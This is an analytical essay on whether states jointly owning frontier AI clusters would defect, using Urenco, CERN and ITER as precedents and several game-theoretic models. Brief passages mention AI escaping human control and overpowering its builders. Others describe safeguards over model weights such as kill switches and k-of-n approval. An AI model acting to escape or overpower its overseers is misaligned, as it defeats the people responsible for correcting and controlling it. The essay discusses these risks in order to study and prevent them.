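# Joint ownership of frontier AI clusters and the incentive to defect

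## What joint owners share and how a partner can defect

States sometimes jointly own a costly or sensitive facility. They split the cost, vote on how to run it and share what it produces. European governments have done this with uranium enrichment and particle accelerators, and a wider group is building a fusion experiment on similar terms. Several researchers now propose the same arrangement for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. Building and running these systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips. A joint cluster would be a large installation of those chips, at one or more sites, owned and governed by two or more states.

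A partner is a state that holds a share in a joint project. The host state is the partner on whose territory a facility stands and whose police and courts have authority over it. Defection means breaking the terms of joint ownership for one's own gain. Every joint project runs that risk. A partner that broke away from a shared laboratory or fuel plant gained little, but one that took sole control of the most capable AI might gain lasting power over the others.

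### Urenco, CERN and ITER

Urenco sells uranium enrichment. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily in a reactor, and most reactors need fuel with 3.5% to 5%, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco reports order book at record levels*. Urenco raises the concentration by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The heavier isotope drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235, and a long series of machines repeats the step until the gas reaches the concentration the customer ordered. The industry measures the work of enrichment in separative work units, or SWU.

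The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, split the last third, according to Urenco's *Governance*. Britain, the Netherlands and Germany founded the company under the Treaty of Almelo, which they signed in 1970. A Joint Committee of the three governments supervises safeguards, security, exports and changes of ownership, and leaves daily operations to the company. Any one government can block a decision because the committee decides by consensus, as Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) point out in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*. The owners have a claim on the profit but do not divide up the enriched uranium. Urenco sells its services to more than 50 customers in over 20 countries, and in 2025 it made a profit of €249 million on revenue of €2,096 million, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025*.

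CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, produces measurements and scientific papers. CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 countries that fund and govern it. They hold no shares, because CERN is a separate legal person, but they control it as owners would. Each state's contribution is based on its national income. For 2026, CERN set Germany's at 20.4% of a total of about 1.23 billion Swiss francs, the United Kingdom's at 15.1% and Estonia's at under 0.2%. Each state still has one vote in the governing Council. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars CERN from work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

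ITER is a fusion experiment under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and the other six bear 9.1% each, mostly by delivering finished components and buildings instead of money. In return, according to ITER, every member receives all of the scientific results and intellectual property that the project generates, regardless of its share of the cost.

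### Why defection paid little

A partner that left Urenco could still buy enrichment, either from Urenco or from the other sellers that supplied most of the world market (Urenco had nearly 30% in 2013, by Hibbs and Rengifo's figures). A host state that seized the plant on its soil would do somewhat better, but its gain would be limited. Urenco's *Half year 2026 unaudited financial results* (2026) puts the spot price at about $200 per SWU at the end of June 2026. At that price, Urenco's entire capacity of 17.2 million SWU a year, spread across four countries, would bring in about $3.4 billion a year before costs. The host would get only one country's portion of that, and would probably frighten off customers whose contracts run into the 2040s. It might also struggle to build more centrifuges because, as Hibbs and Rengifo describe the arrangement, a separate company owned the designs, and the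 plants were in principle "black boxes" to the firms that operated them.

A state would gain even less by seizing CERN or ITER. It would control a machine whose findings it could already read, and would lose most of the foreign staff and money that keep the machine running. Members can also leave lawfully. CERN's convention has long allowed a member to withdraw with notice, as Spain did in 1969 before it rejoined in 1983.

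The sum for Urenco covers only fuel, but centrifuges can also make uranium for nuclear weapons, and to a state that wanted a bomb the design was worth far more than any dividend. A. Q. Khan stole Dutch centrifuge know-how in the 1970s, and it ended up in secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran. The theft shows that the value lay in knowledge a thief could carry away, but not that joint owners cheat one another, since none of those countries was a partner in Urenco. The line between civil and military use is not fixed for the partners either. The British government has asked Urenco to help it supply reactor fuel for defence, according to taz's *Deutscher Urananreicherer*, a German newspaper report.

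### What a joint AI cluster would produce

A cluster of AI chips can both train models and run them. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Running models produces software, research, designs, intelligence analysis, or whatever other work the owners ask for.

Partners would have to share computing time and model weights differently. Computing time resembles enrichment capacity because an hour used by one partner is unavailable to the others, and partners could divide it by quota or sell it. Weights are closer to a scientific result, because any number of partners can hold a copy. CERN publishes its results, which removes the motive to steal them. Partners in an AI project could publish the weights too, but that would give the model to every government and armed group outside the project,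 which is much of what they would have wanted to prevent. They would most likely keep the weights secret, but joint ownership would then be awkward because a thief could copy the file without removing the original.

Large estimates of how much more sole control would be worth than a share rest on an intelligence explosion, the very fast AI progress that would follow if AI systems did most of the work of improving AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the example of algorithms becoming so much more efficient within a year that the same chips could do roughly 100,000 times as much. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.) A state that had such progress to itself could reach a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power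 large enough for it to dominate all others. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) suggests that the leading project might then, for example, automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very rapidly, disarm rival militaries without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from building a comparable system.

They rightly call this speculative. In the same note, they also allow for a future in which bottlenecks are severe and competitors soon catch up. They say the outcome depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long it lasts and how far the leading project can manage without outside suppliers. Nobody has measured any of the three for a case like this, so nobody knows the size of the prize. But even a modest chance of a very large prize matters to a partner deciding whether to trust the others.

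Game theory has a name for the quantity at issue. The temptation payoff is what a partner gains by defecting while the others still keep to the agreement. Write it as T. Suppose that staying in gives a partner a share s of a project worth V, that defection succeeds with probability p, and that a failed attempt costs the defector C in sanctions, lost access or worse. Defection then pays if

pT − (1 − p)C > sV.

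Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project is worth 100, the partner's share is 15%, and a failed defection loses the partner 100. If the most a defector can win is the project itself, T is 100, and defection is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 57.5%. If the chance of success is one in five, T has to exceed 475. No partner in Urenco could have hoped to win nearly five times what the company was worth. A state that expected a decisive strategic advantage might hope for that and more, because it would win the cluster and also gain a hold over everything its former partners owned elsewhere.

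The formula overstates the case for staying in one respect. It treats sV as guaranteed, but a loyal partner's share depends on the other partners staying loyal too.

### Five forms of defection

Partners in a joint cluster could break its terms in five ways.

| Form | Example in a joint AI cluster | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving to build alone | A partner quits, recalls its engineers and trains a rival model on its own chips | Any partner with the money, chips and talent |
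| Seizure by the host state | Troops or a court order place the data centre under the host's sole control | The host state |
| Copying the weights | An insider sends the trained model to a national data centre | Any partner with people or software inside |
| Denying partners their share | The host cuts the foreign partners' connections and keeps all the computing time | Mainly the host state |
| Secret use | A partner runs an undeclared weapons project on the shared models | Any partner with access, the host most easily |

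A partner can leave without defecting if it gives notice under the rules, as CERN's members may. Leaving becomes defection when the partners have promised to do no frontier training outside the project, a promise that Forethought would include in the founding treaty.

The host state has the most ways to defect. Its police can enter the building, its courts can give the seizure a legal form, and its grid supplies the electricity. Forethought's design puts half of the data centres in the United States, and Forethought considers it a central danger that the US could take full control of them once the project has created AGI. One of its safeguards is a kill switch, which lets designated partners disable a data centre or its chips. Another is k-of-n approval, a rule enforced by cryptography or hardware under which an action needs the consent of at least k of n partners. Forethought would apply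 this rule to the encrypted weights, so that nobody could unlock them without the consent of two-thirds of the founding members.

A minority partner with no data centre on its soil cannot seize one, but it can withdraw, and it can copy the weights if its staff get close enough to them. A copy is of limited use without a large stock of chips to run it on, so the partner might gain most by passing the weights to a rival power that already has the chips. The host and the minority partner therefore have different things to fear from each other, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the other. For instance, locking foreign engineers out of the building makes it harder for them to copy the weights but easier for the host to use the cluster secretly.

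### Joint ownership and cooperation bodies

As of late 2026, no frontier cluster appears to belong to several states. This is inferred from who is building the clusters, so it could miss a secret project. The funding is overwhelmingly private and American. The biggest US technology companies are spending about $670 billion on compute clusters in a single year, or about 2% of US GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, and proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies in response. The European Union plans "AI gigafactories", large clusters for training and running frontier models, but interface, a European policy institute, doubts that Europe has enough frontier developers to use their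 full capacity.

Joint ownership of frontier AI exists only as a set of proposals. Some use CERN as the model, though RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found no consistent view of what a "CERN for AI" would be for and sorted the candidates into five concepts. Others, such as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), instead use Intelsat, the organisation that states founded to own a global satellite network.

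States have been quicker to set up bodies for cooperation. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia and Brazil, have signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, a report on a popular technology site. The organization's stated aims are to share ideas, encourage research and work towards common approaches to safety and technical standards. Membership lets a country take part in those discussions, while joint ownership also gives it a claim on particular chips and what they produce, and a vote on their use. This affects defection because a country that leaves a standards body takes no weights or computing time with it, and the host has no shared data centre to seize.

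There are four competing views on whether a prize as large as a decisive strategic advantage would break a joint cluster. One is that it would, because of a commitment problem: a partner that will later be strong enough to break the deal cannot credibly promise not to. Another is that partners would stay, because a race between separate projects, or an AI system that nobody can control, would endanger the defector too. Sceptics expect any lead in AI to be partial and brief, and so too small to justify defecting. Forethought and others who favour joint ownership argue that the high stakes are the reason for it, since the outcome to prevent is sole control by one state, and that partners should build the cluster so that defection is hard.

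## The case that a decisive prize breaks shared ownership

No court can force a state to honour a joint venture, so partners rely on their future need for each other. A partner that cheats gains now but loses trade and trust later. A decisive strategic advantage might remove that deterrent, because the winner would no longer need its former partners and they could no longer hurt it.

### When punishment comes too late

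Game theorists study the ordinary case as a repeated game. Suppose that each partner earns r in every round in which all of them cooperate. A partner that defects earns a larger amount t once, the temptation payoff for a single round. The others then stop cooperating, and from the next round on everyone earns only b. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a partner puts on the next round compared with the present one. Lasting cooperation is worth r/(1 − d) and defection is worth t + db/(1 − d), so cooperation lasts if

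d ≥ (t − r)/(t − b).

All numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. Let r = 1 and b = 0.5. If defection brings in 1.2, cooperation lasts as long as d is at least 0.29, so partners need very little patience. If defection brings in 10, d has to be at least 0.95. Partners need more patience to resist a larger temptation, but a patient enough partner can still resist it. With d at 0.99, a partner would stay loyal even if defection brought in 50.

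This assumes that there is always a next round in which the others can punish the defector. Suppose instead that defection succeeds for good with probability q, and that no punishment follows a success. Set d at 0.9 and t at 1.2, and let the lasting win be worth 30 in total. Lasting cooperation is worth 10. A failed attempt is worth 5.7, because the defector gets 1.2 once and 0.5 a round from then on. Defection pays if

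30q + 5.7(1 − q) > 10,

which is true once q passes about 0.18. The one-off temptation of 1.2 was too small to matter before. A chance of roughly one in five that the gain is permanent is enough to change the decision.

Patience hardly helps here, because a partner that cares more about the future also cares more about winning it. At d = 0.9, a win worth 30 is equivalent to 3 per round for ever. If d rises to 0.99 and the win still pays 3 per round, the threshold for q only rises from 0.18 to 0.20, and even greater patience cannot raise it above 0.20.

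Fear of the other partners strengthens the incentive to defect. If a partner sees a 5% chance in each round that someone else will take everything, staying in is worth about 6.9 to that partner instead of 10. Defection is then the better choice once q exceeds about 0.11, even if the same danger continues after a failed attempt.

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), makes the point with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers a quiet life to a gunfight. Both would accept a deal to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep it. Meeting every day for years would not help, because tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating until the other side cheats and then retaliating, works only if the victim survives the cheating.

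### Unequal gains from an equal share

A partner can profit from a joint project and still have reason to leave it if another partner profits more. Realists in international relations have long argued that states care about their position relative to others as well as their own gains. Kenneth Waltz argued, in a passage quoted in Open University teaching material, that two states will not cooperate, even when both would gain a lot, as long as "each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities".

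The opposing school, neoliberal institutionalism, assumes that states mostly care about their own absolute gains, and is more hopeful about cooperation. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that the two schools need not disagree about what states want. He uses a simple game to show that concern about relative gains can come from the constraints states face. A government that wants only prosperity for its citizens can ignore a neighbour's larger gain if the neighbour has no way to use it against them, but has to care if the neighbour can turn that gain into military force.

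Equal shares of an AI project could produce very unequal gains. Suppose every partner receives an identical copy of the model weights. The partner with the most chips at home can run the most copies, and the partner with the largest arms industry can build more of what those copies design. The United States controls most of the world's AI computing capacity, so it could gain far more than its partners. The smaller partners would be better off than if they had no model, but more exposed to the United States than before.

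Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation when only two states are involved, but finds that it matters much less as the number of competitors grows. That should reassure a consortium of a dozen similar countries, but it is less reassuring for a project in which only one or two members could use the results to dominate the others. Snidal also allows that relative gains may affect cooperation when a few states matter most.

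### Promises that a stronger partner will not keep

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always some deal that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fail to make it. One of his answers is that they hide their strength and bluff about it. The other is the commitment problem, in which the side that is about to become stronger cannot credibly promise to behave later as if it were still weak. This can prevent a deal even when both sides want peace and foresee the same future.

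In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state makes a demand in each period, and a declining state either accepts it or fights. Once the rising state has grown stronger, it will demand as much as the declining state would concede to avoid war. The declining state knows this in advance. The rising state can offer generous terms now, but even conceding everything currently in dispute may not make up for many years of poor terms later. If the expected loss of power is large enough compared with the damage from war, the declining state fights while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon argues that it does so because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

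Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same logic applies beyond wars between states, including to coups and civil wars. It holds wherever the parties are dividing a stream of benefits, cannot commit to future shares, and can each use some kind of force to lock in a share now, though doing so destroys part of the total. Bargaining fails when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the parties would save by avoiding the conflict.

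His version of the preventive case gives a simple test. Let c be the fraction of the benefits that fighting destroys, and g the coming fall in the declining side's chance of winning. If the parties are patient, the declining side prefers to fight now when

g > c/(1 − c).

If war would destroy half of what the two sides are dividing, the shift in power, g, would have to exceed 1 to justify attacking, which is impossible, so they keep the peace. If war would destroy a fifth, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Two nuclear powers would probably destroy too much for war to be worthwhile. Partners in a joint cluster may not be deterred in the same way, because they can lock in a share while destroying much less. One can copy the weights, another can recall its engineers, and the host can shut the others out. If a move like that wasted only 5% of the value, a shift in power of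 a little over five percentage points would justify it, unless the other partners could impose further losses on whoever made it.

Suppose the partners expect the host to pull ahead within two years because it has more chips and can put the joint models to military use sooner. The host promises to keep sharing and may well mean it, but the other partners can foresee that they will have no way to enforce the promise by then. They might copy the weights now, withhold chips or components the host needs, or leave and build something of their own while they still can. The host can foresee this too, so it has a reason to shut them out first. On this account, the project is in most danger when the partners first see who is likely to win, and the weaker side may well be the one that breaks it up.

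The danger is greater when moving first gives an advantage. Fearon compares a state's chance of winning when it strikes first with its chance when it strikes second. If the difference is greater than the combined harm that fighting would do to the two sides, as a share of the value at stake, no division of that value will keep both of them from attacking. For example, a host might have a 90% chance of keeping the cluster if it moves first, but only 50% if its partners have already copied the weights and sabotaged the machines. If the combined harm from fighting were less than 40% of the value at stake, at least one side would want to strike however they divided it.

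Fearon also describes disputes over things that are a source of power. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they did not trust him to stop at the islands, and the Winter War followed. Computing time on a frontier cluster is similar, because a partner that wins a larger quota this year may be able to insist on an even larger one next year.

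Making concessions in small steps can avoid this last problem. In later work that Powell discusses, Fearon found that states never fight in such a dispute if each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. War requires a jump in the balance of power, and in Powell's version of the model the jump has to be fairly large. The speed of AI progress therefore matters a great deal. If models improved gradually, partners could keep adjusting quotas and safeguards. Adjusting would be much harder if a new model could suddenly do most AI research work, especially if one partner got to use it first.

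History gives only partial support to the idea that fast shifts of power break agreements. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts of power as "exceedingly rare", so the argument holds only if AI is an exception. Even 1914 fits the idea only in part, because German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power but also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down over Serbia. Fearon thinks the fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but was not the only cause. He also notes that a rising state can avoid the problem by giving away some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals take compensating territory. The host of a cluster could do the same by moving chips abroad before it pulled ahead, but it would have to want the partnership more than the lead.

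### Applying the argument to superintelligence

Several writers have applied Fearon's work to AI, though mostly to rivals rather than partners. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers a country that builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, on its own. The author thinks this would more likely than not give the country a decisive strategic advantage. Ordinary treaties hold partly because a country that cheats would lose trade and military cooperation, but a state that can dominate everyone else doesn't need to worry about losing either. The author argues that other countries might gladly accept a superintelligent neighbour that shared its wealth, but they could rely only on its goodwill.

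Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that this would end in war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. They also cite writers who doubt that the advantage would be decisive. Fearon himself expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others expect spies to close the gap. Still, Rendall and his co-authors think a state might risk nuclear war if it could clearly see a rival's intelligence explosion under way.

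Most of the practical obstacles on the paper's list protect a joint cluster less well than they protect a rival's programme. A partner does not need to bomb a data centre if its own staff work inside, and the host does not need to send missiles across a border. Disbelief in superintelligence would still help protect the cluster, but it may not last. The same paper quotes Donald Trump in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leaders who believe in a decisive prize have a motive to defect, which could break up a partnership even if the belief is false.

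### From the first AGI to a world government

MacAskill and Hadshar argue in their January 2026 note for Forethought that the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government without anyone having planned it.

One assumption of the argument is that developers can align AI, meaning they can make it pursue the aims they choose. Someone then has to decide what those aims are. The most obvious arrangement is for the AGI to follow a written constitution, with the project's governing board deciding unclear cases and approving any changes. The board would then have final control over the project's AI systems and over the more advanced systems those systems build. If a large enough intelligence explosion follows, the project soon has superintelligence while others do not. Unless someone quickly constrains it, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage. It could then choose whether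 to hand power back, for instance by publishing its models.

The argument is strongest if AI progress is very fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one project. If a project depends on foreign chipmakers at every stage, they have a chance to object. The note claims only that nobody can rule out such progress, and its authors describe it as work in progress.

They also argue that joint ownership would make the project harder to stop. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A single government's project has no higher authority over it, but other countries could threaten war or cut off essential chipmaking supplies until that government gave them access to the weights. A multilateral consortium could better resist such pressure because it would have more military power, might include the whole chip supply chain,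 and would leave fewer hostile countries outside.

MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a multilateral project, because the other governments can resist one that turns authoritarian. That only works if the partners can restrain each other. As a coalition gets better at removing outside threats, its members depend more on its internal rules, and a single member would gain more by evading them. A majority on the board, or the physical means to ignore the board, would be worth almost as much as the world government.

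Two of their proposals show how difficult it would be to write rules that survive a shift of power. They would fix each country's voting weight in advance, which removes one way of gaining power inside the project. Under one person, one vote, a country could take control after AGI by rapidly creating new citizens, including digital ones. They would also make the founding arrangement temporary and have the partners renegotiate it after a set number of years, since people will be better able to design a permanent system with AGI's help. This is a sensible way to avoid locking in mistakes, but the most important negotiation could then fall just after one partner has become much stronger than the others, and the weaker partners would foresee this when they signed.

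### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, argues that in a certain kind of race, even a great danger would not hold everyone back. Some would rush to use a powerful AI even though doing so might kill them.

Two states compete to deploy AGI, and the one that goes first is the leader. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize worth V. The follower gets a share S of the prize, which Tan takes to be close to zero, and the leader gets the rest. With probability 1 − π the system is unsafe and each state suffers a loss of D, whichever of them deployed it. The leader also pays a cost I. The payoffs are

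leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it drops out when the state compares the two. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A state prefers to lead once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), which does not depend on D. Deployment has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which is higher and does depend on D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. In it, a state expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway because it expects to lose more by coming second.

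In this invented example, the prize is 50, the cost is 10, the chance of safety is one half and the follower's share is zero. The last column assumes that both states hold back and neither gains or loses, which is not one of Tan's two payoffs.

| Loss from ruin (D) | Deploy first | Wait while the rival deploys | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | −35 | −50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −485 | −500 | 0 |

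Going first beats coming second by 15 in every row. Raising the loss from ruin, D, from 100 to 1,000 makes both outcomes far worse but leaves the gap between them unchanged. It also widens the suicide region, from prizes worth between 20 and 120 to prizes worth between 20 and 1,020.

Nuclear deterrence is different because a state that does not strike first can expect to survive. Tan gives waiting a value of about zero in a nuclear standoff, so the expected loss from war counts fully against striking first. In the race to AGI, a rival's mistake could ruin every state, including those that wait. Only the winner gets the prize, so each state has a reason to race rather than wait.

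A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has an extra reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium. Suppose the state gives itself a 60% chance of a safe deployment and its rival 50%. If D is 100, going first reduces the expected loss from ruin by 10, which offsets the whole cost of deployment. The state would then rather deploy first than let its rival do so, even for a prize worth almost nothing. In this version, a greater danger speeds up the race.

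In the model, reliable monitoring calms a race while every state is still far from AGI, because each can see that it has time. Near the end, monitoring shows the laggard that it is about to lose, and Tan expects it to deploy whatever it has, safe or not. Engineers from several countries working in the same cluster would probably know sooner than outside inspectors which partner was about to break away. That early warning could give the other partners time to stop it, but it could also prompt them to break away first.

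### What the suicide region depends on

The most important assumption is that if a state does not deploy, its rival will. In the suicide region, a state that deploys expects to lose, so it does better if both hold back. With D at 100, for example, deploying yields −35, while holding back yields zero if the rival also waits and −50 if the rival deploys. The state will therefore deploy only if it thinks its rival will. Tan accepts that he is modelling a race that has already begun. He contrasts his result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which states choose beforehand whether to race, and restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Partners who have just signed a treaty are closer to that earlier choice. They would enter Tan's race only if they believed that one of them was about to break away, though the commitment problem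 gives them grounds to suspect it.

The cancellation also depends on both states having the same chance of a safe deployment. Tan lets safety improve with time, but he compares the leader and the follower at a single moment, with the same odds for both. Suppose that by holding back, a state gives its rival another year for safety work, which raises the chance of safety from 50% to 60%. With D at 1,000, the expected loss from deploying first is still 485, but the expected loss from waiting is now only 400. The state would wait, and greater danger would make it more willing to do so, which is the reverse of the saviour premium. Shared danger can therefore speed up or slow down a race, depending on whether each side thinks that holding back would make the eventual deployment safer.

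Finally, the argument holds only if the loser gets almost nothing. If the follower kept 30% of the prize, going first would no longer be better than coming second in the example, whatever the value of D. Tan proposes a treaty to share the winnings for this reason. To stop either state from deploying before the two together could expect to gain, the treaty would have to give the follower about 45% when D is 100. Joint ownership is a promise of the same kind, and an equal split that held would remove the motive to go first. But the winner would have to share the prize after it had become too strong for anyone to force it to, so the treaty faces Fearon's commitment problem. A loser that could catch up within a year or two would not need the promise, so the argument depends heavily on how long a lead in AI would last.

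## The case that shared danger keeps partners in

A partner that breaks away from a joint cluster might win everything, but it might also start a race that ends in its own ruin. Its former partners would probably rush to build their own systems, leaving everyone less time for safety work and more reason to fear a war. Even a selfish partner does better by staying if the race would be dangerous enough and the others would notice the breakaway in time to join it. In simple models built by several writers, this danger can hold an agreement together, but mostly when the prize for winning is modest.

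### When cheating does not pay

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements that rely on special AI chips, which can prove what they have computed or refuse to run forbidden work. In an appendix, they model two states that have already signed such an agreement. Each can keep to it or secretly break it, for instance by training a model that the rules forbid. Once the other side finds out, it abandons the agreement too, and the two race. The model has four quantities:

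- U(C) is the value of an agreement that both sides keep. Aarne and Petrie set it to 1 and measure everything else against it.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If it is 2, winning is twice as good as cooperating.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, through loss of control over AI, a war or catastrophic misuse.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the side that defects first goes on to win, provided there is no catastrophe. It is close to 0.5 if the other side notices at once, and higher if the defector has time to build a lead.

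Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. The expected value of defecting is therefore the value of winning multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the chance of winning, and the agreement is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. Defection is then worthwhile only if P(W|D) is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. A state would need odds of almost three to one to have a reason to cheat, and they think good monitoring would make such odds very unlikely.

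They base the 0.1 on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise the figure to 0.1 because an unrestrained race would be more dangerous than a future that might include cooperation, and because the researchers probably left out wars caused by competition over AI. The exact figure matters little here, since lowering P(doom) to 0.05 only reduces the limit from 0.74 to 0.70.

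The value of winning, U(W), matters much more. They estimate that it would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to how much it held, and near 1 for a state that mainly wanted to keep what it had. They chose 1.5 as a compromise and warn that defection becomes very tempting at 2 or above unless the danger is also greater.

A state that is already ahead has less reason to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might join. If U(W) is 1.5, P(doom) would have to be above about 0.17, or the weaker side would have to offer concessions that made the agreement worth more to the leader.

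### Larger prizes and a misprinted threshold

The previous section was about a prize far larger than 1.5. If P(doom) stays at 0.1 and U(W) rises to 2, the limit on P(W|D) falls to 0.56. If U(W) is 10, the limit is 0.11, and a state would defect for a one-in-nine chance of winning.

Faster detection cannot solve this. In the model, detection can at most turn a head start into an even race, which the defector still wins half the time. With P(doom) at 0.1, defection then pays once U(W) exceeds about 2.2. Joining the race would not deter a partner that expects more than that, so the others would have to be able to stop it.

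Greater danger makes cooperation more stable, but by less than Aarne and Petrie claim. They write that if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), cooperation is stable whatever the value of P(W|D), the probability that a defector wins the race if it survives. Their own inequality gives a different threshold. In the hardest case, P(W|D) is 1, and cooperation is stable only if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is below 1, so P(doom) has to be above 1 − 1/U(W).

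The two thresholds are equal only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 10, the printed threshold is 0.1 and the correct one is 0.9. With P(doom) at 0.2, for example, the printed rule implies that nobody would defect, yet defecting into an even race is worth 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4, four times as much as cooperating. The error does not affect the 0.74, which comes from the correct inequality, but it does reverse the effect of a bigger prize. Under the printed rule, the bigger the prize, the less danger it takes to deter defection.

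Their assumption about losing also makes agreements look more stable than they would be. As Aarne and Petrie admit, most states would rather submit to a rival than have AI destroy them. If losing is worth L, the expected value of defecting is

(1 − P(doom)) × [U(W) × P(W|D) + L × (1 − P(W|D))].

With L at 0.3, the limit in the main example falls from 0.74 to about 0.68. The table shows the effect for larger prizes. The two limit columns assume a P(doom) of 0.1, and the threshold columns assume that losing is worth 0.

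| Value of winning, U(W) | Limit on the defector's chance of winning if losing is worth 0 | Limit if losing is worth 0.3 | P(doom) that always deters, as printed | P(doom) that always deters, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

This is compatible with Tan's finding that a larger share for the loser calms a race, because the share in Tan's model goes to a state that waited, and so rewards waiting. Here it goes to a state that defected and then lost, which makes defection less risky. A treaty that promised something to the losers would therefore do better to exclude any partner that had broken away.

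Aarne and Petrie mention another weakness that matters when the prize is decisive. They hold P(doom) fixed, but a defector with a long lead could spend part of that lead on safety work, so the partner most likely to win the race would face the least danger from it. Danger deters defection better when the partners are nearly level and each would have to rush.

A defector's chance of winning the race also depends on the safeguard. Partners who can only monitor each other may notice a violation quickly, but each still has chips that it could switch to forbidden work overnight. Hardware that blocks forbidden work makes cheating harder, but a state that found a way around the block would have a better chance of winning than under monitoring alone, because its rivals' chips would stay locked.

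### The Manhattan Trap

Aarne and Petrie assume that cooperation is always worth 1, but a loyal partner gets that only if the others are loyal too. In their main example, if the first to defect wins 60% of the time, defecting first is worth 0.81 and reacting to someone else's defection is worth 0.54. A partner will then stay only if it trusts that the chance of the other defecting first is below about 41%.

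Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt. Each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, and to defect if the other defects. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to defect whatever the other does.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. The title refers to calls for an American crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. Advocates of such a programme assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that a race under them would be too dangerous to be worth entering.

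Their first danger is a preventive war of the kind that Fearon's model describes. A nuclear power that expected a rival's project to disable its deterrent might attack the data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small. The racing state could avoid this if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then the rival would not be racing. It could also try to hide the project, which would be hard with data centres of that size. Otherwise it would have to hope that the rival held back because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that nobody would have time for safety. Without good security, spies could steal the model weights and erase the lead, but better security would give the rival more reason to attack.

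Another danger is losing control of the AI. AI would give a state a decisive advantage only if it improved faster than rivals could copy it, and that pace would leave engineers little time to learn how to control each new system. A system able to defeat every army could also overpower the state that built it.

Finally, the few people in charge of such a system could use it against their own country. Katzke and Futerman worry mainly about American democracy, but the same risk applies to any host state that seized a joint cluster. That state would have expelled the foreign partners who might have monitored the people running the cluster.

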